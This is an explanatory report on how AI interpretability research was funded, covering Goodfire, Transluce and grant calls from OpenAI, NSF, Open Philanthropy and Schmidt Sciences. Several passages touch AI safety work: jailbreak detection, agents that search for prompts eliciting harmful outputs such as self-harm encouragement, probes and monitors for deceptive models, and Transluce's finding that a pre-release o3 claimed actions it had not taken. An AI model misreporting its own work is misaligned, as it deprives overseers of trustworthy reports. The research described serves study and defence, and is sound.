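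Menlo Ventures and Anthropic modelled the Anthology Fund on the iFund, which Apple and the venture firm Kleiner Perkins set up in 2008 to get developers building for the iPhone. Amodei told CNBC that Anthropic wanted to learn from developers and improve its products. Menlo had first invested in Anthropic in 2023 and led a $750 million round in 2024, according to CryptoRank. Menlo later called its stake in Anthropic the largest investment in its history. A fund that draws promising startups towards Anthropic therefore benefits Menlo through both the startups and its Anthropic shares, which makes Menlo a poor independent judge of Anthropic's research.

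Goodfire's announcement in August listed Menlo among the investors but did not mention the Anthology Fund or Anthropic. In December 2024, Menlo Ventures' *Unveiling the First Cohort of Anthology Fund-Backed AI Startups* (2024) listed Goodfire among 18 companies picked from thousands of applications. The others included a nutrition app and a company that helps radiologists read scans. The following April, Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) stated that Menlo had first backed Goodfire in the seed round, as one of the Anthology Fund's first investments.

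Anthropic was connected to Goodfire from the seed round on, through a fund that carried its name and gave founders Anthropic credits and time with its engineers. Anthropic owned no part of the company until 2025, when it bought a stake that AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code* put at $1 million.

It is less clear how much the connection influenced the round. Investors usually agree terms some weeks before a company announces them, so Menlo either decided very quickly or was already talking to Goodfire before the fund opened. If they were already talking, Menlo may have put the Anthology name on an investment it would have made anyway. Lightspeed, which led the round, had no part in the fund. However, Menlo Ventures' *Q2 2025 Update from the Anthology Fund* (2025) lists companies of "strategic benefit to Anthropic" as one of three kinds of investment. For companies of that kind, being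 useful to Anthropic is itself a reason to invest, whatever the published results. Menlo did not say which kind Goodfire was.

### The investors' reasons

Lightspeed's *Goodfire* (2024), published on the day of the announcement, gave the firm's reasons for investing. It mentions the research once, as "recent research results from major AI labs" which suggested that it was possible to "map" the brains of language models, and names no paper or laboratory. The description fits Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet best, though OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 would fit too. Lightspeed went further than either team had, writing that engineers could now make "surgical modifications" to a model's behaviour. Anthropic had produced striking changes by pushing features far outside their normal range, but this fell short of precise control.

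Deng described mechanistic interpretability as a new approach that researchers and developers were turning to, and claimed that Goodfire's product was the first to apply it in practice. She cited no interpretability results, and neither she nor Lightspeed mentioned Anthropic or its papers.

Lightspeed described each founder's career and added that Nick Cammarata, who had worked on interpretability at OpenAI, was advising Goodfire. Deng quoted Cammarata as saying that Goodfire had "the best team" to close the gap between research and practical use. She introduced him as a leading researcher formerly at OpenAI but did not mention that he was an adviser, so readers of her announcement alone would have mistaken an adviser's endorsement for an independent one.

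Work-Bench, one of the smaller investors, already knew one of Goodfire's founders. In *Goodfire raises $150M Series B to advance the frontier of AI interpretability* (2026), the firm wrote that it had known Ho for more than eight years and had backed RippleMatch, and it called the Goodfire investment "rooted in community & long-term conviction". Work-Bench gave these reasons after Goodfire had done well and may have tidied them up, but its earlier investment in RippleMatch is a matter of fact. South Park Commons also knew a founder already, since McGrath had joined it that spring.

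Lightspeed and Goodfire both argued that customers needed the product. Lightspeed wrote that retraining a model is expensive and imprecise, that changing the prompt is trial and error, and that governments would increasingly require companies to explain what their AI systems do. Deng cited a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one negative consequence from unintended model behaviour. The survey is reasonable evidence that faulty AI bothers companies, but not that interpretability would fix the faults or that a company would pay for it when it could rewrite the prompt for free. In 2025, Menlo also gave a reason based on demand, saying that people would not accept black boxes making decisions that govern their lives. An investment made for that reason depends on interpretability working eventually, but not much on how well it worked in 2024.

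The founders' links to famous laboratories are harder to classify. McGrath started DeepMind's interpretability team, which is prestigious but also good evidence that he could do the work. The 2024 announcements named Google DeepMind and OpenAI as laboratories, and Anthropic appeared only through its connection to Menlo.

Funding announcements are marketing, and Lightspeed's partners may have read the papers closely without saying so. But when they invested, Goodfire was about two months old and had no public product. The published results, nearly all by other people, were a reason to invest in some interpretability company, but the only reason to choose Goodfire in particular was its founders. Seed investors often choose companies for their founders because they have little else to go on. Most of Lightspeed's stated reasons would still have applied if sparse autoencoders had disappointed,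 since the same team could have moved to another method and the same customers would still have had faulty models.

### The research preview

Goodfire's first release, in September 2024, was a chat interface that used a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters. In *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, McGrath and his colleagues explained how they built it, and this time they cited the research, including Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* and the paper by Cunningham's group. They trained the autoencoder on activations from the residual stream at layer 19, using essentially the loss described above. Apart from the weight on the penalty, the training settings came from an April 2024 update from Anthropic's interpretability team.

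Goodfire's main change was to train on a public collection of real chatbot conversations, because features trained on ordinary web text did not transfer as well to chat. The company suspected that many of the features that steer a chat model's style fire on the hidden markers between speakers' turns, which web pages lack.

Claude labelled each feature by reading text that activated it strongly or weakly, much as it had in Anthropic's tests. Goodfire then checked the labels by asking a language model to use them to distinguish text that activated the feature from text that did not. In a harder version, the non-activating text came from features with similar labels. The method had trouble with many of the most influential features, which often fire on punctuation or formatting. Claude tended to describe those as being about the punctuation, when they probably stored something about the surrounding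 text.

A user could ask which features had contributed most to a given word in the reply. The software estimated this by calculating how much a small change in each feature would raise the model's score for that word compared with its average score for all words. The user could then turn a feature up or down. The autoencoder's copy of an activation is imperfect, so Goodfire kept the part it had missed and added it back:

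x = x̂ + ε

x̃ = x̂ₙₑw + ε

As before, x is the activation, x̂ is the autoencoder's copy, and ε is the difference between them. x̂ₙₑw is the copy after the user has changed a feature, and x̃ is the activation that goes back into the model. If the user raises a feature's strength from 2 to 5, the activation moves by 3 in that feature's direction and is otherwise unchanged. This preserves whatever the dictionary has missed, but users cannot adjust those parts of the activation. The highest setting was the strongest activation Goodfire had seen for the feature in its labelling data, whereas Anthropic's best-known examples used ten times a feature's maximum.

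Repeated trials revealed two problems that matter for a product. Some features changed the output reliably, while very similar ones did almost nothing. Goodfire guessed that the model spreads some concepts over several layers, so an autoencoder at one layer captures only part of them. The dictionary also contained near-duplicates, which is unsurprising because the sparsity penalty is the same for two features at strength ½ as for one at strength 1. Strengthening one copy usually produced the behaviour, but suppressing it, as a company might want to do with its chatbot, often required weakening several.

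### Ember

Goodfire launched its commercial product, Ember, on 23 December 2024. Ember let programmers send text to a model on Goodfire's servers and read or change the model's features as it ran. It supported two Meta models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire publicly released its sparse autoencoders for both models in January 2025, and *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* reported an average of 91 active features per token for the 8B model and 121 for the 70B model.

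Users could search for features by name or give Ember two sets of example conversations and ask which features distinguished them. With Auto Steer, they could describe the behaviour they wanted and let the software pick the features and their strengths. They could also set conditions, such as turning up the model's refusal feature whenever Ember detected an attempted jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. Contrary Research listed the price as $0.35 per million tokens for the small model and $1.90 for the large one.

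Goodfire gave little evidence that this worked. It tested the refusal method on prompts from StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, and claimed that the method made the model drastically harder to jailbreak without affecting performance. Ordinary users might still notice a loss if the detector often mistook harmless questions for jailbreaks. In another demonstration, Goodfire used three features, including "business expansion", to classify the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy. The announcement did not report how a simpler classifier did on the same text, so it is hard to know whether 75% is good.

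Goodfire's researchers ran the most informative test in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024). They asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate, and Claude rated each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and pirate style. At a strength of 0.4, a few pirate expressions appeared, and at about 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6, most of the facts were still right, apart from the galaxy's size. At 1, many were wrong, and at 1.4, all were wrong. Claude still gave the last answer a high score because the researchers had not asked it to check facts.

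This test covered one feature and one question, and the researchers did not compare steering with asking the model to talk like a pirate. They were open about their findings and did not know why steering damaged the model's recall of facts. For a company that wants a chatbot with a different tone, the loss of accuracy at higher strengths would be a serious drawback, and it fits badly with Lightspeed's talk of surgery.

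McGrath and colleagues also reported a conflict between Ember's two main uses. Smaller dictionaries with fewer active features seemed better for steering, while detection probably needed larger ones. The dictionaries also still missed part of what the model was doing, and they wrote that early evidence suggested this was not simply a matter of scale. That was a less encouraging view for an investor than the one in Anthropic's 2023 paper.

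## Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, from October 2024

On 23 October 2024, about two months after Goodfire announced its seed round, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Transluce relies mainly on donors. Its first release described a model's ordinary neurons, whereas Goodfire used features learned by a sparse autoencoder. Transluce's donors were therefore funding research that did not rest on Anthropic's dictionary-learning results.

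### The founders and their reasons

Steinhardt, the chief executive, is an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a former research scientist at OpenAI, according to his SCAI conference biography, *Jacob Steinhardt*. Schwettmann, the chief scientist, worked on interpretability at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* credits her as a co-leader of MAIA, a project that used an AI model to study neurons in another model. Given a neuron, MAIA proposed inputs that might activate it and used the results to design the next experiment. Transluce's tools grew out of the same idea of using one model to study another.

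In an open letter, the founders argued that AI companies "cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety" because commercial priorities give them a conflict of interest. They said outsiders should be able to check the tools used to inspect models, so Transluce would release its own as open source. It would begin with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and would work with the leading laboratories and governments once the public had vetted its methods. They also thought that people could not inspect modern models by hand, because there are too many activations and too many possible prompts. They wanted to train AI systems to do most of the inspection and explain what they found.

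The founders' only explanation in the letter for making Transluce a nonprofit was that an independent nonprofit could host a public discussion about best practice. They made a fuller case for donations when they asked for money a year later.

One reader of the letter objected that if everyone has the test, people will optimise for the score, whereas an organisation that runs the test as a service knows how many attempts each AI company has made. Optimising for the score is a serious problem for safety tests. It matters less for tools that help a researcher look inside a model, because there is no pass mark.

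### The donors

On its company page, *Our Purpose*, Transluce thanks "a variety of philanthropists and foundations", including Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures, without giving amounts or dates. Schmidt Sciences is the research charity of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy. It had already funded Steinhardt before Transluce produced any work, and later named him in an announcement of research awards as a past early-career fellow of its AI2050 programme. That fellowship may have been based on a careful reading of his research. Like Work-Bench with Goodfire, Schmidt Sciences therefore knew a founder from earlier funding.

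According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of the laboratory's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of it was unrestricted donations, and AI developers as organisations paid nothing. Anthropic's staff gave this money even though Transluce had chosen not to use Anthropic's best-known method. Some of them probably judged the work on its merits, which they were well placed to do. Their ability to give may also owe a lot to the rising value of Anthropic's shares, which has little to do with interpretability.

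### Describing every neuron in a model

The main technical report of the first release, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), presents descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in one part of each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two months later Goodfire offered sparse autoencoder features for the same model through Ember.

Their starting point was OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a 2023 project in which GPT-4 described each neuron in GPT-2 and then scored the descriptions. Transluce's version had three steps:

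1. Choi and colleagues ran a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text through the model. For each neuron, they kept the excerpts with the highest and the lowest activations, because this model's neurons can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.
2. An explainer, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that they had trained for the job, read 10 to 20 of those excerpts with the most active words marked. It wrote 25 candidate descriptions.
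3. A simulator, a version of Llama trained for this purpose, read a candidate description and some new text and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token, from 0 to 10. The team kept the candidate with the best predictions.

The score is the correlation between the true activations a and the predictions p, with ā and p̄ for their averages:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)² )

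Suppose a neuron's activations on the four words "Homework is due Friday" are 0, 0, 8 and 10. The description "deadlines" might lead the simulator to predict 0, 0, 10 and 10, which gives a score of 0.99. The description "words about school" might lead it to predict 10, 0, 0 and 0, which gives a score of −0.57. The team calculated each score over 20 excerpts that activated the neuron strongly and five random excerpts. The random excerpts lower the score of any description so broad that it fits everything.

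Writing many candidate descriptions for each neuron made a large difference. For one neuron, a description that mentioned technical or context-specific words scored 0.04, while a list of word fragments such as "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Each additional candidate helped less, so the team also trained the explainer on its own highest-scoring descriptions, chosen from 50 that untrained GPT-4o-mini had written for each of 2,000 neurons. The untrained version would have needed about 150 candidates to match the trained one with 50.

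To test the automatic descriptions, four people described a few neurons, and the highest scorer, an author of the report, went on to describe 100. The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the person's 0.55, and the automatic one scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. However, the explainer had tried 25 descriptions per neuron and the person only about three. The simulator may also have favoured the explainer's descriptions, because it had learned from similar ones. When Choi and colleagues repeated the scoring with a larger Llama model that had no such training, the gap narrowed to 0.38 against 0.34. The explainer is about as good as a skilled person at this task, and far cheaper. The whole job cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron, while the person needed more than three minutes for each.

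A correlation of 0.61 is a good score, but it means a description accounts for only roughly 37% of the variation in a neuron's activity, and most of the test text consisted of excerpts that activated the neuron strongly. The team found that neurons that mattered for a particular answer were sometimes only moderately active, and the description might not apply at that level. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature had a similar weakness. The descriptions also cover only what a neuron responds to, not how the model uses it.

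### Why neurons and not a dictionary

Choi and colleagues cited the dictionary-learning work on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 and noted that their method could also describe sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. They described neurons instead because good descriptions of neurons were already useful "without the computational overhead of training SAEs".

The team did encounter superposition, as some neurons it had labelled as being about the Bible were active on unrelated text. The team suggested that this might be informative, because a neuron that fires for the wrong reason could be the source of a model's mistake.

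In 2025, Arora's group at Transluce tested the choice directly and found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cited the research as a reason to fund the laboratory, saying that finding circuits "works fine with neurons" and needs no elaborate substitutes. Transluce shared Anthropic's broad aim of naming what is inside a model, but its method came from OpenAI and from Schwettmann's work at MIT. Losing faith in sparse autoencoders would therefore not have given a donor a reason to stop funding Transluce.

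### Monitor and the investigator agents

The second tool, Monitor, used the neuron descriptions to let a user see which groups of neurons had influenced Llama's answer to a question, and weaken or strengthen a group by describing it in ordinary words. The software grouped related neurons automatically, though Choi and colleagues acknowledged that it sometimes missed the informative groups.

A reader of the founders' letter reported trying Monitor after Llama answered that "berry" contained no letter r. Monitor showed active neurons for currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is also an abbreviation for rupees. With those neurons suppressed, the model correctly answered that there were two. The reader compared this with a similar fix for a question about whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger. A single success does not establish that the neurons caused the mistake in general, and suppressing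 them might also spoil answers about India.

The third tool worked from the outside. In ordinary testing, a person writes a prompt and looks at the response. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, reversed this by choosing a response, such as a harmful instruction or an invented fact, and searching for prompts that would produce it. They trained a language model, the investigator, to approximate the probability of each prompt given the response. Bayes' rule gives that probability as

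P(prompt | response) = P(response | prompt) × P(prompt) / P(response)

The first factor favours prompts that make the model give the chosen response, and the second favours prompts that are likely as text, which rules out strings of gibberish. Trying every prompt is impossible, so the researchers did the training once and could then quickly get suggested prompts for a new response. The paper passed peer review and appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025.

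The founders wrote that their tools already extended to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One commenter asked how this was possible, since neither model's parameters are public. The founders probably meant the investigators, which work with prompts and responses, rather than Monitor, which needs activations.

### From neurons to behaviour

Much of Transluce's later work, like the investigators, is about what models do. Its most widely adopted product, Docent, helps people analyse transcripts, the records of everything an AI agent did and wrote during a task, which can be far too long to read in bulk. 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a recruitment page run by the mathematics video channel, describes one use. GPT-5.1 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line. Using Docent, Transluce found that the newer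 model had run out of time on 49% of attempts, against 29% for the older one, and that the test's instructions never mentioned a time limit. The extra time-outs are enough to explain the lower score, but they don't prove that the newer model is as capable, because some of those attempts might have failed anyway.

Another project, from June 2025, dealt with behaviour too rare for ordinary testing to catch. If a model encourages self-harm in one response out of 100,000, a tester who reads 1,000 responses has about a 1% chance of seeing it. An automated search for prompts that cause the behaviour also struggles, because it almost never gets a success to learn from. Transluce developed the propensity bound, a calculated minimum for how often, and how strongly, a model's responses meet a criterion written in plain language. Researchers could train an investigator to raise this number even when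 no sampled response had yet shown the behaviour. They tried the method on open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families and found ordinary-looking prompts that led models to encourage self-harm. Because the bound is a minimum, a high value can show that a risk exists, but a low value does not show that a model is safe.

Transluce returned to activations in December 2025 with Predictive Concept Decoders. One part of the system turns a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and another answers questions about the model's behaviour from that list. The decoders are trained to answer these questions correctly, which is closer to what an auditor wants than the accurate copy of the activation that sparse autoencoders are trained to produce. The laboratory reported that the decoders' accuracy and readability improved with more training, and that they revealed jailbreaks, secret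 hints and planted concepts that the model itself did not report. Its example came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model by the standards of the time. In August 2026 Transluce published work on scaling activation oracles to models with a trillion parameters. These oracles are models that answer questions about another model's activations.

Interpretability has become a smaller part of the laboratory's output. Transluce's *Research* lists 26 reports up to 6 November 2026, besides the founders' letter and two news items. Judging by their titles, studies of a model's internals account for:

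- two of the three reports in 2024
- four of the seven in 2025
- one of the 16 in 2026

This count is rough because two general pieces from 2026 about training AI models for oversight may also cover internals, and volunteers wrote three of that year's reports, all short investigations of AI agents on the public internet. Still, there is a clear shift away from interpretability. According to MIT News, Wired had introduced Transluce as a "nonprofit interpretability startup", but by 2026 most of Transluce's reports were model evaluations or incident investigations. This is consistent with the founders' promise to help people understand AI systems, which is a wider aim than interpretability, but donors who gave specifically for interpretability got less of it over time.

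### The Manifund appeal

In December 2025 Transluce ran an end-of-year fundraiser. Its appeal on Manifund, where Apollo Research had also raised money, gave a target of $11 million for the year, more than Goodfire's seed round. Transluce hoped to raise $2 million of that through Manifund. The table applies the appeal's rough percentages to the full target.

| Use | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Existing research: more engineers, ten times the computing, an infrastructure team | 60% | $6.6 million |
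| Evaluating new models and urgent risks, such as manipulation and harm to children | 15% | $1.65 million |
| Standards, advice to governments and support for other evaluators | 10% | $1.1 million |
| New research, such as the side effects of further training | 10% | $1.1 million |
| Office, legal and other overheads | 5% | $0.55 million |

Transluce's budget has no separate line for interpretability. Most of that work falls under existing research, along with Docent and the investigator agents, so a donor could not tell how much of a gift would fund it.

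Transluce earned about 20% of its funding from customers. It did not identify them in its appeal, but they cannot have included AI developers in 2025 if its stated policy is accurate. It did mention contract work for the European Union's AI Office and listed large enterprises among Docent's users. If the 20% applies to the same year as the donation figures, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI gave 38% of total funding and other donors about 42%.

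Transluce argued that donations would keep it running while it built its earned income into a sustainable business, pay for public-interest work that customers would not fund, and let it hire senior staff and commit to longer projects. The first need is temporary, but the public-interest work would still need donations even if the business did well. Transluce wrote that its most likely failure would be moderate success, in which it made good tools that people used but that had little effect.

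Nanda commented in support of Transluce, citing specific work that included Docent, the concept decoders and the neuron circuits. Ethan Perez of Anthropic praised the investigators and the laboratory's fresh approaches to interpretability. Transluce's list of public endorsers included Percy Liang of Stanford, who was also one of its advisers, a co-author of the investigators paper and Steinhardt's doctoral supervisor. Nanda's comment is better evidence for a donor because he named results that others can check.

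By mid-2026 the appeal had brought in 2% of what Transluce had hoped to raise on Manifund, where the page *Jacob Steinhardt* lists four donations of $10,000 and one of $250. The appeal mentioned other sources, so the whole campaign may have raised more, but the Manifund total suggests that small public donations would not pay for a laboratory of this size.

### What a nonprofit can and cannot do

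A nonprofit can publish findings that would drive away a company's customers. In April 2025, Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have done things it had not done. According to Transluce, more people viewed its report on social media than viewed OpenAI's own release. A supplier that depended on OpenAI's fees would have had a strong reason to soften the report or not publish it. Transluce also gave away its neuron descriptions. Goodfire released its autoencoders too, but it needed paying customers for Ember.

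Transluce can still have conflicts of interest as a nonprofit. It needed access to o3 before its release, and AI companies can refuse access to evaluators they find troublesome. It also gets almost a third of its revenue from Anthropic's employees, so it might hesitate to publish something that lowers the value of their shares. Transluce tries to limit these conflicts by refusing money that comes with editorial control, holding no shares in AI developers, and keeping staff with a significant financial interest in a developer away from evaluations of that developer's models. It discloses what proportion of its revenue comes from developers and their employees, and as of November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations. These rules go further than anything in the announcements of Goodfire's seed round, in which Menlo, a large shareholder in Anthropic, took part.

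A company's main advantage over a nonprofit is that it can raise more money. Goodfire's later $150 million round was almost 14 times what Transluce was trying to raise for a year. Transluce also has no shares to offer its staff and competes for engineers with laboratories that do, although it claims it regularly wins. A nonprofit also has to persuade its donors again each year, whereas a company with enough paying customers can stop raising money.

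## Grants from foundations and governments, 2023 to 2026

Transluce raised its money one donor at a time. From the end of 2023, interpretability researchers could also apply to larger grant programmes run by companies, foundations and governments. Each funder announced a sum and described the research it wanted, usually with interpretability as one topic among several. These calls for applications are good evidence of what funders thought of the research, because the funders published their criteria before choosing whom to pay, whereas Goodfire's investors explained their choice afterwards.

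### OpenAI's fast grants

OpenAI opened its Superalignment Fast Grants programme on 14 December 2023, about two months after Anthropic's paper on the one-layer model. The programme offered $10 million for research on the safety of AI systems more capable than people, which OpenAI thought could arrive within ten years. At the time, OpenAI made its models safer by training them towards answers that people rated more highly, but it expected superhuman systems to pose new kinds of problems.

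OpenAI's Superalignment team offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals, and one-year fellowships worth $150,000 to graduate students, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*. OpenAI particularly wanted to fund interpretability, among other directions, and suggested it could be used to build an "AI lie detector" that would work from a model's internals.

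According to the poster, at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, one of Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisations, while OpenAI publicised and ran the programme. Aschenbrenner (2023), who helped start the grants at OpenAI, also thanked Schmidt in a note with the same title. One award went to engineers and computer scientists at Oxford who planned to use mechanistic interpretability on language models. The University of Oxford (2024) reported an acceptance rate below 2%.

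OpenAI said it made the grants because of a danger it expected, a reason that would have applied equally before Anthropic's paper. OpenAI also had its own interpretability researchers, who had published automatic descriptions of GPT-2's neurons earlier that year. The grants are therefore weak evidence that dictionary learning drew in new money.

AI companies also paid into the AI Safety Fund, which started in late 2023 and had more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded the Forum as their industry body, backed the fund along with several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences. The fund was meant to support AI safety research in general and independent tests of AI models.

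### The National Deep Inference Fabric

In May 2024, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $9 million for Northeastern University to build the National Deep Inference Fabric. Northeastern's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024) names David Bau as lead investigator.

Interpretability researchers have to record a trained model's activations while running it, a step called inference. NSF noted that many language models have more than 100 billion parameters. At two bytes each, 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes of memory, more than a single graphics processor of the time could hold, so few universities could run such a model themselves. The Fabric runs large open models for researchers on DeltaAI, a computing cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, and lets them see the models'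 internal computations.

Sethuraman Panchanathan, then the agency's director, justified the award by saying that people did not yet fully understand how chatbots operate and that the Fabric would let American researchers look inside them. Eleni Miltsakaki, who managed the programme, connected it to the White House's executive order on safe AI. Bau called the strength of modern language models one of the most pressing mysteries facing scientists. These reasons do not depend on any particular method, and a researcher could use the Fabric to train sparse autoencoders, study single neurons or fit linear probes.

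NSF committed the money in stages. According to HigherGov, a database of US government awards, the sum committed rose from $1,609,400 at the start to $6,191,643 by October 2025, about 69% of the total.

Open Philanthropy had supported Bau's research three times before October 2023. Large federal awards usually take many months to prepare and review, so his team probably planned the Fabric before Anthropic's first dictionary-learning paper or soon after it. His record is a more likely explanation for the award than Anthropic's results, although the attention those results drew to the field may have helped.

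### Open Philanthropy's 2025 request

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, opened a much larger call in February 2025. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Grants would usually be between $50,000 and $5 million. Applicants had until 15 April to send a 300-word description of their idea, and Open Philanthropy invited the strongest to write a full proposal.

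The call covered 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy put a star on its favourites and a dagger on areas where it would be hard to persuade. It acknowledged that the list leaned towards areas its own evaluators knew and was not meant to rank what mattered most. It placed seven of the areas under "model transparency". The conditions refer to white-box methods, which use a model's internals, and black-box methods, which use only its inputs and outputs.

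| Area | Mark | Main condition for applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Star | Compare with the strongest black-box methods |
| Activation monitoring | None | Compare with strong baselines, such as a model fine-tuned or prompted to do the same job |
| Finding feature representations | None | Name the weakness of sparse dictionary learning that the project tackles |
| Toy models for interpretability | None | Name the phenomenon to explain, or choose a small network that is likely to teach something new |
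| Externalizing reasoning | None | Train a model that is weak without written reasoning and much stronger with it |
| Interpretability benchmarks | None | No fixed condition, but a preference for realistic test networks |
| More transparent architectures | Dagger | Eventually build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70M, and test whether it is easier to interpret |

Finding feature representations is the area closest to Anthropic's papers. In its longer guide, Open Philanthropy (2025) called sparse dictionary learning "a significant breakthrough" and then described several faults:

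- Some concepts may not be straight directions in the activations. A model might, for example, store the days of the week as points around a circle, which a dictionary of directions describes badly.
- The part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild seems to matter, and it does not seem to be going away.
- It is unclear how many features really have a single meaning.
- The features may not be the model's smallest units, as Anthropic's team had suspected when its base64 feature split into three.

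Open Philanthropy accepted that small improvements might fix these faults, or that researchers might find uses for sparse autoencoders in which the faults do not matter. But many people were already working on such improvements, so it preferred to fund methods that differed more from sparse autoencoders. It suggested looking for features that are active most of the time, such as a word's position in the text. The sparsity penalty discourages an autoencoder from learning such features even if the model uses them. It also suggested breaking down the model's parameters instead of its activations.

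Open Philanthropy also wanted applicants to guard against "probe hallucination", in which a probe learns a concept from its training examples although the model does not represent it. One check is to train the probe again with shuffled labels. If it scores 90% with the true labels and 88% with the shuffled ones, it is probably just good at memorising examples, so the 90% is little evidence that the model represents the concept. Another check is to train the probe on a model with randomised parameters, much as Anthropic had done with its autoencoder.

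Open Philanthropy's strictest conditions concerned usefulness. It wrote that few interpretability methods had beaten black-box ones and that practical applications had been limited. It cited a study by Durmus and colleagues, in which using sparse autoencoder features to reduce bias worked no better than rewriting the prompt. Applicants in the starred area therefore had to run the best black-box method on the same task. A white-box method that lost the comparison could still be worth funding, because the two methods together might work better than the winner alone. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's output misses 20% of harmful actions, a probe on its activations misses 30%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either one can raise the alarm, the pair would miss only 6%. If each gives a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions, the pair would do so on about 2%. In practice the two monitors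 may well miss the same cases, so researchers have to test them together.

Outside the transparency group, Open Philanthropy starred research on estimating the probability of outputs too rare to find by sampling. Wu and Hilton had compared two methods for this. Importance sampling, a black-box method, picks inputs that make the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. If it makes the relevant inputs 1,000 times as frequent, it gives each one a thousandth of the weight. Activation extrapolation, a white-box method, learns what activations normally look like and calculates how often similar ones would produce the output. Importance sampling did better, but Open Philanthropy was keener on improving activation extrapolation, because it might work for behaviour so rare, or with such complicated causes, that importance sampling would never find an example.

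Open Philanthropy put a dagger next to research on designing new models to be easier to interpret. It wrote that the topic had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability" and that it might not be able to tell good proposals from bad ones. It had earlier given FAR AI a grant for a project of this kind. None of the other funders said as plainly that part of interpretability attracts more enthusiasm than its results justify.

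In the 2021 call, Olah wanted methods that could in principle scale to large models. By 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had scaled sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether the results were useful. It still devoted a third of its list to transparency, but it shifted its preference from the best-known method to tests of usefulness, which a funder relying on Anthropic's reputation would have had little reason to do.

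### Schmidt Sciences

Schmidt Sciences, which also donated to Transluce, made a first set of grants for AI safety in February 2025. In *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), it announced 27 projects, averaging about $370,000 each, to develop ways of testing large language models. It called AI safety research as a whole "essential yet underfunded", but this does not show whether it thought interpretability in particular was short of money.

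In 2026 Schmidt Sciences opened a pilot programme solely for interpretability. Researchers at universities, national laboratories and nonprofits could apply by 26 May for between $300,000 and $1 million over one to three years. The foundation sought methods to detect deceptive behaviour in language models and steer models away from it. It defined such behaviour as a contradiction between what a model says and what it internally represents as true. Under this definition, a model that recommends a dangerous drug dose is deceptive if it internally represents the correct dose, but not if it learned the wrong one. The answer can be identical in both cases, so reading it may not be enough to tell them apart.

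Schmidt Sciences considered probes the best current method for this. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the activation and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers collect activations from statements they have labelled honest or deceptive, and training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until p is high for the deceptive ones. With w = (2, −1) and b = −1, an activation of (1.5, 0.5) gives σ(1.5), or about 0.82, so the probe would flag the statement. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the probe needs labelled examples and detects only the property it was trained on. It can also fail on kinds of deception that the examples did not include, and the foundation acknowledged that nobody yet had a detector that worked for all of them.

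Schmidt Sciences set conditions similar to Open Philanthropy's. Tools had to outperform baselines that don't use the model's parameters. The foundation excluded improvements to the training objective of sparse autoencoders unless applicants tested whether the improvements helped with monitoring or steering. It also excluded work applying interpretability to scientific discovery, the business that Leap Labs had moved into. It was willing to pay for negative results, including evidence that ordinary further training consistently beats steering methods inspired by interpretability.

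It added that signs of meaningful progress in the pilot might "unlock a significantly larger investment". Few funders make later money depend so openly on results. Its programme page, *AI Interpretability*, also describes a competition in which blue teams try to detect deceptive reasoning that red teams have set up, without knowing in advance what kind of deception to look for. This is a harder test than most published demonstrations, in which the researchers already knew what they hoped to find, as Anthropic's did in the experiment with the forgotten word.

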